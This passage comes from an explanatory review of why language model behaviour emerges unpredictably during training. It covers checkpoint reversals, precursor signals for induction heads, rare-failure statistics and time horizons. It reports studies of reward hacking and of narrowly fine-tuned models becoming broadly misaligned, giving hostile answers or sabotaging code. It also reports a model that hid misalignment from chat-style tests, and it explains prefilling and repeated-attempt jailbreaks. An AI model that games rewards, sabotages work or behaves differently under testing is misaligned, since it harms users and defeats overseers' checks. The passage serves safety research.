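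A toy problem suggests why the timing of emergence is random. Baherwani and colleagues trained small models to predict rows of coloured cells, where each cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the row before. With 512 cells in a row, no model made progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased the attention heads towards the right cells, a model learned the task almost immediately. Adding heads also sped up learning, and they suspect that each head can find a useful pattern independently. If so, when a run learns the task depends partly on when one of its heads happens to find the pattern, and a larger model has more heads that could find it.

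Average benchmark scores reveal little of the variation between training runs. In *PolyPythias*, accuracy was consistent across seeds in all but two of the fifty runs, but models that differed only in seed agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers. Their Cohen's kappa was about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Switching between checkpoints

A model's behaviour can also change from one checkpoint to the next within a single run. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested checkpoints of OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of open models with up to 32 billion and 70 billion parameters respectively. Each of their prompts contains a misleading pattern. In one, the answers to a series of solved sums are 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the next sum has an answer that doesn't fit the series. A model that follows the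 pattern instead of doing the arithmetic wrongly gives the next number in the series.

On this test, OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Scores on ten common datasets stayed stable throughout training. The researchers found similar reversals in other tests. For example, from about 2 trillion tokens onwards, the model could identify a historical figure from scattered biographical facts about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on follow-up questions about that person swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints.

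Wen and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. The switching remained when they measured the difference in probability between the right and wrong answers instead of accuracy. One further training step barely changed the results, even at a high learning rate, so the reversals aren't noise from the latest update. Averaging the parameters of five successive checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them. The team proposes that general methods and shallow patterns compete for limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training affects which dominates. In a small experiment on the sums, continued training on text selected to favour one or the other stabilised the model in the intended direction, but the broader claim about capacity is still a conjecture.

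Baherwani and colleagues, by contrast, report that an ability stayed once it had emerged. The results may differ because copying the pattern gives the right answer in Baherwani's main task but the wrong one in Wen's sums, where it competes strongly with a general method.

The switching matters for safety because later training builds on whichever checkpoint the developer picks. Wen and colleagues took two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, one from 4.5 trillion tokens that scored consistently high on their tests and one from 4.9 trillion that scored consistently low, and gave both the same further training. The high-scoring checkpoint then resisted 53% of prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening words of a harmful answer for the model to continue, while the low-scoring one resisted 21%. In another experiment, they trained various checkpoints on insecure code, which can make a model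 give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Some checkpoints became more misaligned and others slightly safer.

The gap between 53% and 21% overstates the usual difference between neighbouring checkpoints, because the team picked these two for their extreme scores. Scores on two tests that both used film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43 across checkpoints, and scores on film reviews and on topic classification were almost unrelated, so a developer can't check one such behaviour and assume that the others moved with it. The four random seeds behind each of Wen's scores changed only the examples in the prompt, so nobody knows whether a second OLMo3 run would switch at the same points.

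### Larger models

Standard benchmark scores have varied little when researchers have repeated the training of larger models. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights. The standard deviation across the models was 0.21 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, and 0.57 points on MMLU. But the models averaged 25.86% on MMLU, barely above guessing, after training on 210 billion tokens. When the same team trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer, its MMLU score suddenly jumped at about 800 billion tokens. The ten models' MMLU scores were therefore similar before any such jump, which doesn't show whether the models would have jumped at the same point.

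Some developers look for substitutes for repeated training that need less compute. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each and found that benchmarks whose scores varied more between seeds also varied more between the last checkpoints of a single run (R² = 0.82). One run can therefore indicate how noisy a benchmark is. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated only the last 10% of a run, with three different sets of data, and got average scores of 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6. Both methods can miss a second cluster, because a run that has settled in one cluster may show no trace of the other in its last checkpoints, and the three branches shared the first 90% of training.

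Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower task, takes little enough compute to repeat on larger models, and the results can vary very widely between runs. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter agent to click a search filter on a job site that it had kept overlooking. In five runs, it made the right click in 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of test situations. The mean, 53%, is more than 20 points from the result of any run. For their hardest case, ten runs seemed to form two clusters, though the evidence was not conclusive (dip test, p = 0.07). The random seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance. More came from the choice of training examples and from small differences between nominally identical runs, so varying the seed alone would have understated the spread. Sahu and Pandey work at start-ups that have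 not released the test environments, so the result is hard for others to check.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned another 35-billion-parameter model three times, with different random seeds. All three versions reasoned in Greek every time, as intended, but the share of responses missing the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. A developer who had checked only the language would have called the training reproducible.

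A few runs can show that a second cluster exists but not how common it is. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own results, where some of the three to six seeds per setting collapsed while others trained normally. If two of ten runs fail, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3% to 56%. If 40 of 200 runs fail, it narrows to about 15% to 26%. Zhao and colleagues used 200 seeds at each size for addition.

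Training a frontier model 200 times would be too expensive. Even at 3 billion parameters, cost limited *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) to single runs for its main results. In a check with three seeds, the baseline's benchmark average varied by only half a point, but the method's effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so with a single run, the method could have looked either harmful or helpful.

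Zhao and colleagues recommend forecasting both the probability that a large run will succeed and the score it will reach if it does. They have not tried this on large models, and a single run would provide little evidence about whether such a forecast was right, since a predicted 20% chance of success is compatible with either outcome. Once the model is trained, its developer can test for the behaviour directly instead of relying on the forecast, provided someone thought to include it in the test. The result applies only to that checkpoint, and a model retrained with a new seed or new data needs its own test because it may behave differently.

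## Do training metrics give warning before a sudden change in behaviour?

A developer who can afford only one large training run can still examine the model while it trains. If some measurement reliably changed before a new behaviour appeared, the developer could start testing for that behaviour early, or pause the run. Training loss rarely changes in this way, so researchers have looked for signals inside the model. So far they have succeeded mostly with a single ability in small models.

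### Grokking and induction heads

In 2022 Power and colleagues described small networks that learned arithmetic tables in two steps. The networks first got nearly all their training examples right while failing on unseen ones. Much later, they abruptly began to get the unseen examples right too. The researchers called this grokking. For most of the time in between, the training loss was close to zero, so a developer watching it would have concluded that learning was over.

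Nanda and colleagues later worked out how one such network added numbers, and found that its general method had been forming well before its accuracy on unseen examples rose. Researchers call a quantity that tracks such hidden growth a progress measure. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) cautions that a progress measure makes learning predictable only if someone can identify the right one beforehand. It also found too little evidence to conclude that every supposedly emergent ability has one.

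Language models go through a comparable change when they learn to continue a repeated passage, the ability that Baherwani and colleagues found appearing at random times in different runs. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues traced this ability to attention heads that work in sequence. Suppose a text has mentioned "Anna Kovacs" and the word "Anna" comes up again. A previous-token head, in an early layer, attends from each token to the one before it and so records at "Kovacs" that the preceding word was "Anna". An induction head, in a later layer, uses that record to attend from the second "Anna" to "Kovacs" and makes "Kovacs" the likely next word. The induction head can't do this without the record, so the previous-token head should form first.

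### How researchers compute a precursor measure

A precursor measure is a quantity inside a model that changes before the behaviour of interest. For induction, the usual choice is the previous-token score. Let a(t, s) be the share of its attention that a head gives to position s when it processes position t. In a text of T tokens,

previous-token score = average of a(t, t − 1) over t = 2, …, T

For the induction score, researchers feed the model a random sequence of n tokens twice in a row and compute

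induction score = average of a(t, t − n + 1) over the second copy

With n = 50, for example, position 60 holds the same token as position 10, and an induction head attends to position 11. Both scores run from 0 to 1. Random tokens make the test strict because the model can't use general patterns of language to predict the continuation.

Researchers usually record the score of the best head, because an average over heads would hide a change in just one of them. In a model with 96 heads, one head whose score rose from 0.05 to 0.90 would raise the average by less than 0.01.

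How useful a score is as a warning also depends on which attention pattern it detects. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked several kinds of head in three models with about a billion parameters each. Some heads become "attention sinks", which put much of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. In one model, sinks and induction heads seemed to appear together, although more closely spaced checkpoints might have separated them. A monitor that reacted to any new attention pattern could therefore mistake one for the other. The paper leaves open whether measuring heads on natural text instead of random tokens would show the same schedule of development.

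### Dating the arrival of induction in single runs

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested whether the previous-token score can predict when induction appears in each training run. Howe trained 30 two-layer models with identical settings and different seeds on an artificial language in which passages repeat at varying distances. Howe counted induction as present once the model's advantage on repeated text reached 2 nats, which corresponds to giving the right token about seven times the probability, and set the alarm to go off when the previous-token score of a first-layer head reached 0.10.

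Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400 across the 30 runs. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, which is about 15% of the training time before induction appeared. The runs developed induction in almost the same order as their alarms came (rank correlation 0.977). Howe used 15 of the runs to set a forecast window about 300 steps wide, and induction appeared within the window in all 15 of the others.

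To favour the training loss, Howe then chose the loss threshold that worked best after the fact. The loss ranked the runs just as well, also with a correlation of 0.977, but its median warning was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it crossed the threshold 25 steps after the ability appeared. The loss was falling because the model was already learning to copy.

Before the experiment, Howe registered a comparison of the precursor with the loss that used only rank correlation, and the precursor failed to beat the loss. Howe reports the failure and argues that the comparison should also have included the length of the warning. This is reasonable, because a signal that coincides with the event is little use as a forecast, but Howe made the length of the warning, which favours the precursor, decisive only after the results were in.

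A continuous metric can show that something is changing before accuracy does, without showing when the ability will arrive. The models' copying improved a little before the jump, but this early improvement was almost uncorrelated with when the jump came (−0.03).

The arrival times also differed little across the 30 runs. The latest was only 1.31 times the earliest, barely above the minimum spread of 1.3 that Howe had set. Always guessing step 6,525 would never have been off by more than 875 steps. The precursor did clearly better than that, but the experiment doesn't show how it would do on runs whose arrival times differ tenfold.

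### When the training recipe changes

Howe fixed the rule in advance and tested it on ten runs of a wider model with less repetition in its training text, then on ten runs with a new artificial language. The arrival fell within the window in all ten runs of the first set and nine of the second. But halving the learning rate or the batch size (the number of examples used in each training step) more than doubled the gap between alarm and arrival, so a forecast of "975 steps from now" would have failed.

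The ratio of the alarm time to the arrival time was steadier, with a median of 84% across 80 runs. Howe used this to form a new rule, that the ability will arrive at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step at which the alarm came. The rule held in all five runs at a learning rate not tried before, but its forecasts are wide. An alarm at step 5,500 gives a forecast of steps 6,105 to 7,480, which covers most of the range of arrival times in the original 30 runs. Within one training recipe, the rule is therefore not much more informative than knowing when earlier runs acquired the ability.

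The previous-token score can also give a false warning. Howe designed a second kind of artificial language in which looking at the previous token helps prediction even when nothing repeats. In ten runs where induction could not form, the score crossed the threshold every time. Requiring some early improvement in copying at the same check removed all ten false alarms. In ten further runs where induction could form, the combined signal correctly ranked the runs by when induction formed, and it appeared a median of 1,900 steps beforehand. Early improvement in copying was useless by itself for predicting the timing, but it made the previous-token score a far more reliable warning.

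Howe's work on grokking is another reason to be cautious about signals that nobody has tied to a mechanism. The overall size of a network's weights predicted grokking well in ordinary runs, but when an intervention held that size fixed, the median warning time fell to zero. Another signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning but failed on new runs, because it had mostly been detecting the experimenter's intervention.

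Checkpoints from public models show the order of events more clearly than their timing. The precursor appeared before the change in behaviour in seven sets of checkpoints from three model families. In OLMo-2, the previous-token score had already risen at 1 billion training tokens, when the model could not yet copy. It could copy by the next checkpoint, at 21 billion tokens, so the warning might have lasted anywhere from almost no time to nearly 20 billion tokens.

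### A constant that predicted six other models

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, starts from a theory of why abilities appear suddenly. A circuit is a set of parts, such as attention heads, that together produce an ability. Dong assumes that a circuit is worth nothing until its last parts fall into place together by chance. If each of K parts has a probability p of doing so in a given attempt, all K succeed together with probability p^K, and the expected wait grows exponentially with K. Compared with the wait for one part, the wait for the whole circuit is longer by a factor of

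C = e^(β(K − 1))

where β measures how much each extra part adds.

Induction needs a previous-token head and an induction head, so K = 2 and C = e^β. Dong estimated C as 1.241 from five Pythia models, using the step at which each score first reached 0.5. If the previous-token score reaches 0.5 at step 600, the induction score should reach it at about step 745. Dong then kept C at this value to predict when induction would appear in six other Pythia models. All six predictions were within 25% of the observed time, and the median error was 5%. In OLMo-1B, which has a different design and training text, the ratio was 1.244.

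Dong's result is less surprising than it first looks, because the models were so alike. Five of the six were versions of Pythia models trained on text with the duplicates removed. In the five Pythia series that Howe examined, induction appeared between the same two public checkpoints, at 1.07 and roughly 2.1 billion tokens. A guess of 1.5 billion tokens for each would have been off by at most about 40%, and by much less if the true times lie close together. Dong treats the 42.5% error of predictions from 200 randomly chosen heads as the level of guessing. The result needs to be compared with guessing the average arrival time of the five earlier models, which might do far better. Dong also had to interpolate the arrival times, because the public checkpoints are so far apart. Other reasonable ways of interpolating gave median errors between 4.4% and 13%.

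The success doesn't confirm the exponential formula either, because with K fixed at 2 the formula contains only one constant, and any theory in which induction follows its precursor after a fixed proportion of the wait would make the same predictions. A circuit with more parts gives a better test. Dong counted four parts in the circuit that completes a sentence with the right one of two names, for which the formula gives a ratio of 1.241³, or 1.91. The measured ratio was 2.1, which is fairly close, but Dong made the comparison afterwards and doesn't count it as a forecast.

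Dong also found a harmful change that the loss did not show, in which a model became less able to learn something new. Dong trained copies of Pythia-70M on plain text for various lengths of time before adding repeated passages. With no delay, induction formed about 500 steps after the passages were added. After a delay of 600 or 1,200 steps, it took about 1,100 steps, and after a delay of 3,600, it did not form in 4,400 further steps. During the delay, the validation loss, which is the loss on text kept out of training, fell smoothly from 5.46 to 1.63.

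A different measure, the concentration of the heads' attention on fewer positions, did increase, and it closely tracked the growing delay (r = 0.93). Resetting only the weights that determine where heads attend restored the ability to learn induction in all six trials, compared with none of six without a reset. These are small experiments on a small model, but the correlation and the intervention point to the same cause.

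### Is the precursor itself predictable?

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Phase Transitions in Attention* that some abilities arrive with no precursor signal. Dong presents the forecasts as a counterexample, but the two papers conflict less than this suggests. Lavie and colleagues analysed a network with one layer and one attention head, which had to output the preceding token at each position. A previous-token head does the same task, so their result concerns the precursor.

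They calculated which attention pattern best explains the training data, given the number of training sequences P. With softmax attention, the standard kind, the two candidates are a head that spreads its attention evenly over the text and one that attends to the previous token. The evidence for the previous-token pattern grows with P, but the even pattern remains the best solution until P reaches about 300, where the best solution abruptly switches to the previous-token pattern. Networks trained in the usual way followed the calculation closely.

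Under linear attention, a simplified variant often used in theory, the copying pattern grew gradually, so a monitor could have tracked it. Lavie and colleagues infer that softmax attention makes the start of copying "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities".

Lavie and colleagues' conclusion is compatible with the forecasts of induction. A previous-token head could form without warning and still be an early sign of the induction head that depends on it. Lavie and colleagues also varied the amount of data and compared separate networks after training, whereas Howe followed single networks from step to step. A jump in the best solution as the amount of data changes doesn't show how suddenly a given network moves from the old solution to the new one. In Howe's runs, the score had to climb from a baseline of about 0.04 to 0.10 before the alarm went off, and nobody has shown how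 early that climb can be detected.

The same theory also gives a formula for the critical amount of data, which grows roughly as L × (ln L)², where L is the sequence length. Going from 25 to 50 tokens would about triple it. A developer who knew the task as precisely as the formula requires could calculate the threshold without observing any warning. No one has such a formula for a real language model, which has many layers and is trained on natural text.

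### Forecasting an ability nobody has identified

Researchers had known about induction heads and their precursor for four years, and both preprints base their forecasts on that knowledge. Neither forecasts an unknown ability, and Howe says that most abilities of concern have no known precursor.

Dong offers a partly automatic way to find a precursor. Given a test of the ability, the method disables attention heads one at a time in a checkpoint from just after the ability appeared, to identify which heads the ability depends on. It then searches earlier checkpoints for the heads in this group that formed first. The method recovered the known circuit in 10 of 11 cases. But it needs a model that already has the ability, so at best it could find the precursor in one model and help a developer watch for it in the next. It also works only soon after the ability appears. By the end of training,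 models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters had several interchangeable copies of the copying circuit, and disabling any single head made almost no difference.

An earlier method avoids circuits altogether. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, noticed that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that more fine-tuning examples move the starting point further. They described this with two formulas:

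accuracy = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

L is the model's pretraining loss, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, B is the score before the ability appears, and A is how steeply accuracy rises afterwards. E(D) is the loss at which the rise begins. The researchers fitted the constants to fine-tuned small models, then reduced D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to forecast the loss at which a model will start to succeed without fine-tuning.

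They used checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters to predict where the ability would begin in models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true loss, their criterion for success. They also left out the stronger checkpoints to test how far ahead the method could predict. It worked with about a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear on MMLU and GSM8K, but required about half on CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement.

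A margin of 0.1 nats can correspond to a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues applied the method to a hard programming benchmark and predicted that the ability would start to appear about 0.15 nats beyond the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters. They estimated that this would take a model with about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no model of that size to test the forecast.

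Patel and colleagues' proxy metrics, which rely on expert solutions, serve the same purpose without fine-tuning. Both methods work without the developer knowing how the ability works, but someone must still name the task and supply examples. This is difficult for unwanted behaviour, which developers often don't think to test for.

### Misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then sometimes gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model is one that acts against people's intentions or interests.

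The training loss here was the average error on the coding examples, so it measured only how well the model was learning to write the code in the dataset. The problem showed up in a separate measure, the share of bad answers to unrelated questions. In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the fine-tuned models did not become broadly misaligned. Both sets of models had learned to write insecure code, so a low loss on that code could not have shown which set would become broadly misaligned.

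Misaligned behaviour can be common once it appears. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined models fine-tuned on narrow sets of medical, financial and sports examples. The models answered 168 questions from outside those fields eight times each, and 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their answers, respectively, were misaligned. At the lowest rate, ten independent answers would include at least one misaligned answer about 96% of the time. A developer could therefore have caught the problem with a very small test, provided it covered the right subjects.

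The same paper used a more graded measure, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to a fixed harmful answer and a fixed harmless answer to the same question. After fine-tuning, the harmful answer had become relatively more probable in at least 49 of 50 pairs for each model, and in nine of ten further pairs. This measure could in principle change before a model starts giving harmful answers of its own. But the paper compared the original model with the finished ones, so it doesn't establish which change comes first. One of the three models had also written the fixed answers, and the researchers had selected the 50 pairs from its output.

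### An abrupt turn during fine-tuning

In 2025 Turner, Soligo and colleagues made the onset of emergent misalignment easier to study. They produced it in models with as few as half a billion parameters, and by training only a rank-1 adapter, a small addition to the network that changes its output along a single direction. They reported that this direction turned suddenly during training, and they linked the turn to an abrupt rise in misalignment. The fine-tuning loss measures neither this direction nor the model's answers on other subjects.

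*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) measures the turn at step t as the cosine of the angle between v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t), where v(t) is the adapter's vector at step t. The cosine is −1 when the vector moves in a straight line, 0 when its path makes a right angle, and +1 when it doubles back. The calculation needs v(t + 5), so it can't detect a turn until five steps after it happens. It would give advance warning only if the behaviour changed after that.

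The same paper applied the measure to its own training runs and found a sharp spike at step 200, but the misalignment scores did not change with it. The researchers also alternated between training that made the model misaligned and training that corrected it. The measure had several peaks and troughs in every phase, and the swings grew larger in later rounds. A developer who treated such spikes as alarms would have had many to investigate, and at least the most prominent one did not correspond to a change in behaviour.

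A more promising signal may be available before fine-tuning begins. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment affects the answers to some questions much more than others. The original model's internal activity while it read a question could predict how aligned its answer would be after the narrow fine-tuning. This might help a developer choose which questions to test, though it assumes that the fine-tuning will cause misalignment.

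Zhang and colleagues also tried different learning schedules to find a run that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned, and they found no strong example. So in these experiments, a developer could not have avoided the problem by choosing among runs with similarly low loss.

People disagree about how broad emergent misalignment is. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* objected that much of the evidence comes from requests for open-ended advice, which is a fairly narrow field. If that is right, the results show misalignment across fewer subjects than the term suggests, and a test limited to other kinds of request could miss it.

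### Misalignment that follows reward hacking

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The average reward is the training metric here, as the loss is in pretraining. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by making code exit before its tests can report a failure.

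In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about reward hacks and trained it on real coding tasks where those hacks were possible. Its misalignment scores on a range of tests rose sharply at the point in training when it learned to hack. It became more likely to cooperate with malicious users and to sabotage code, although the training had not taught it to do either.

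Average reward does not separate reward hacking from real solutions, because a successful hack earns the same reward. Suppose one model solves 70% of its tasks, while another solves 40% and hacks 30%. Both have an average reward of 0.7. If the second model used to solve 50% and never hacked, its average reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.7 while the share of tasks it solves has fallen from 50% to 40%.

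The measures that did change were the share of attempts containing a hack and the scores on the misalignment tests. Because they rose together, the share of hacks is better for detecting misalignment as it emerges than for predicting it. A developer can compute that share only by inspecting the attempts with some idea of what a hack looks like. The rate of hacking is also not enough to determine how misaligned a model will become. A model trained with instructions that permitted hacking in that setting still learned to hack but became much less misaligned elsewhere.

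MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave a misaligned model ordinary safety training, using prompts that resembled chat conversations. Afterwards, the model behaved well on chat-like tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks. Its average score on the chat-like tests alone would have made the training look successful.

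## What do a good average score and a test without failures say about rare failures?

Suppose a developer tests a system on independent questions, of the same kinds and in the same proportions as users will ask. The average failure rate is then enough to calculate the chance of at least one failure in use. It is much less informative about where failures will occur, and even if there are no failures in the test, there may still be thousands in use.

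### What the mean determines

Jones and colleagues define aggregate risk as the chance that at least one of n answers shows a given behaviour. If query i produces the behaviour with probability pᵢ and the model answers each query once,

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The product is the chance that every answer is free of the behaviour. Nobody knows the individual probabilities before the queries arrive. But if the queries are independent draws from a population whose mean elicitation probability is m, each answer has a chance m of showing the behaviour, and the formula becomes

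aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

How the failure probability is spread across queries no longer matters. Every query might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, or one query in 10,000 might always cause one. Either way, the chance of at least one failure is 63% over 10,000 queries and more than 99.99% over 100,000.

The spread of failure probabilities across queries matters again when the list of queries is fixed. If a company sends the same 100 prompts every night and each fails 1% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in a night is 63%. If one prompt always fails and the others never do, the average is still 1%, but the chance is 100%. For a fixed list of n prompts with average failure probability m, the lowest possible chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

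### Asking the same question again

The mean is also not enough to predict failures when users repeat a question. For three models that each fail in 1% of answers, the table gives the share of questions that have produced at least one failure.

| Attempts per question | Every question fails 1% of the time | 10% of questions fail 10% of the time | 1% of questions always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
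| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 10% | 1% |

After 100 attempts at each question, the model in the second column has answered most questions incorrectly at least once. The model in the last column always answers 99 questions in 100 correctly, but anyone who asks the remaining one gets a wrong answer every time.

A test with one answer per question can't distinguish these models, however many questions it has, because the number of failures follows the same distribution for all three. Asking each question twice distinguishes them, because both answers fail for one question in 10,000 with the first model, one in 1,000 with the second and one in 100 with the third.

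The models also differ in worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among the queries. It is 1% for the first model, but 10% for the second and 100% for the third once the queries include a bad one. This risk matters most when someone is trying to cause the failure, because an attacker who finds a query that always works can reuse and share it. A developer can use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to try to estimate the worst-query risk from a smaller test.

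Rabanser and colleagues argue that if an agent always fails on the same identifiable tasks, its developer can debug those tasks or block them, which is much harder when the agent fails on different tasks from run to run. But someone has to find those tasks first, and if they are one in a million, an ordinary test probably won't include any.

### Why repeated attempts follow a power law

Differences between questions also explain a puzzling result about repeated attempts. In 2024 Brown and colleagues gave language models many tries at each of a set of mathematical problems, and counted a problem as solved if any try succeeded. Hughes and colleagues did the same with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In both cases, the average success rate after k attempts roughly followed

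−log(average success rate) = a × k^(−b)

where a and b are constants. When the success rate is high, the left side is almost equal to the share of problems still unsolved. Ten times as many attempts then divide that share by 10^b, which is a power law.

If the model solves a single problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. This falls exponentially with k, much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed that individual problems follow this exponential curve and showed how averaging many such curves produces a power law.

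For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, the average share still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 50% after one attempt, 10% after 9 and 1% after 99. If p were 0.5 for every problem, the share would also be 50% after one attempt, but 0.2% after 9 and practically zero after 99. Progress slows in the first case because the easy problems are soon solved and most of those left are hard.

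Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1). A small b means many nearly impossible problems and slow progress. The average success rate on one attempt doesn't determine b, since the two sets of problems above have the same average.

A successful jailbreak can be a rare failure of a model. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 adds almost nothing to the average success rate for a single attempt, but it has a 63% chance of working at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 159 harmful prompts and found the expected excess of low success rates for most of the models. The exception was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Every prompt jailbroke it within the allowed number of attempts, so no highly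 resistant prompts were left to slow the average, which rose faster than a power law as attempts increased.

The explanation also leads to a better way of forecasting. The researchers fit a distribution to the success rates of individual problems, including those with no successes so far, instead of extending the average curve. On simulated data with a known exponent, this cut the relative error about tenfold. On real data, the two methods agreed closely for mathematics but less closely for jailbreaks.

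Some prompts may never work, which is a problem for both methods because the average would then level off instead of continuing to follow the power law. No finite number of failed attempts can distinguish a prompt that never works from one that works once in a billion tries.

### Failures with a shared cause

So far we have assumed that attempts fail independently, but failures in use often share a cause. For example, an airline's AI agent might handle 1,000 bookings a day and fail on 0.1% of them in the long run. If the failures are independent, at least one booking fails on 63% of days, and ten or more fail on about one day in ten million. The long-run failure rate is also 0.1% if the agent fails only when an update renames a field in the airline's database, which happens on one day in 1,000 and makes every booking that day fail.

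With the shared cause, the chance of any failure on a given day is only 0.1%, but a day with failures has 1,000 of them. An airline with staff to fix one booking a day might prefer the independent failures. A test on a day without the shared cause would find nothing wrong, even with thousands of bookings. Rabanser and colleagues point out that agent benchmarks usually hold the environment fixed, whereas companies that use agents often move databases and change data formats.

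### A test with no failures

If a model fails none of N independent trials, its average failure rate on the test is zero. The usual 95% upper bound on the true rate is the rate p at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/N

For 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. The true rate may well be zero, but the test can't rule out about 1,000 failures in a million uses. Ten times as many trials, all without a failure, would lower the bound only tenfold.

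Other industries work to much stricter limits. Rabanser and colleagues cite a safety standard for industrial systems that requires the probability of dangerous failure to be below 1 in 100,000, and an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. To support the first limit by testing alone, a developer would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. The second would take 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic error, or about 340,000 years.

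The bound also covers only the failures the test detects. If the grader misses half of them, the bound on the true rate doubles, to 1 in 500. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to look for safety violations in their agents' work, and list the model's unreliability as a limitation.

Clustering weakens the result further. A developer might reach 3,000 trials by asking 300 questions ten times each. If failures depend on the question, the ten answers to one question are partly repeats of the same evidence. A standard correction for the precision of a mean is

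effective sample = N / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where k is the number of trials per question and ρ is the correlation between failures on the same question. If ρ is 0, all 3,000 trials count. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 545, and if ρ is 1, only 300. The upper bound then rises from 0.1% to about 0.55% or 1%. The same correction applies to several questions about one passage, or to many prompts made from one template.

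A clean test gives no information about ρ, because there are no failures to correlate. The cautious choice is to assume that ρ is 1 and count questions instead of answers. For example, a model that always fails on 1% of questions has a 5% chance of passing a test of 300 questions, even if each is asked ten times, but almost no chance of passing a test of 3,000 different questions.

### Groups hidden in the average

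A test can also contain many failures that follow a pattern the average doesn't show. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems that classified people as male or female from photographs of their faces. IBM's system misclassified 12.1% of faces overall, but only 0.3% of lighter-skinned men and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

Separate scores for small groups are much less precise than the overall score. Suppose a group makes up 1% of a test with 3,000 questions, and the model answers every question correctly. The 95% upper bound on the model's failure rate is 0.1% for users as a whole, but 9.5% for the group, because only 30 of the questions cover it. To get equally strong evidence for both, a developer has to collect far more questions about the small group than its share of users would suggest.

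Averages over different abilities can hide just as much. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, measure how far models score from the human average, in standard deviations of human scores. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on competition mathematics and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles. A reader who saw only the mean of these two results, 0.49, would think the model was slightly better than the average person at both.

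Morris and colleagues propose publishing the spread of these scores as a "jaggedness index". It was 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which improved much more on the puzzles than on mathematics. Two tasks can illustrate the method but are too few to describe a model. The index also doesn't show which ability is weak, so users would need the separate scores.

### Two time horizons for one model

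The best-known measure of progress in AI agents sets its success rate at 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR runs a model about eight times on each task and fits a curve to its success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

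success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

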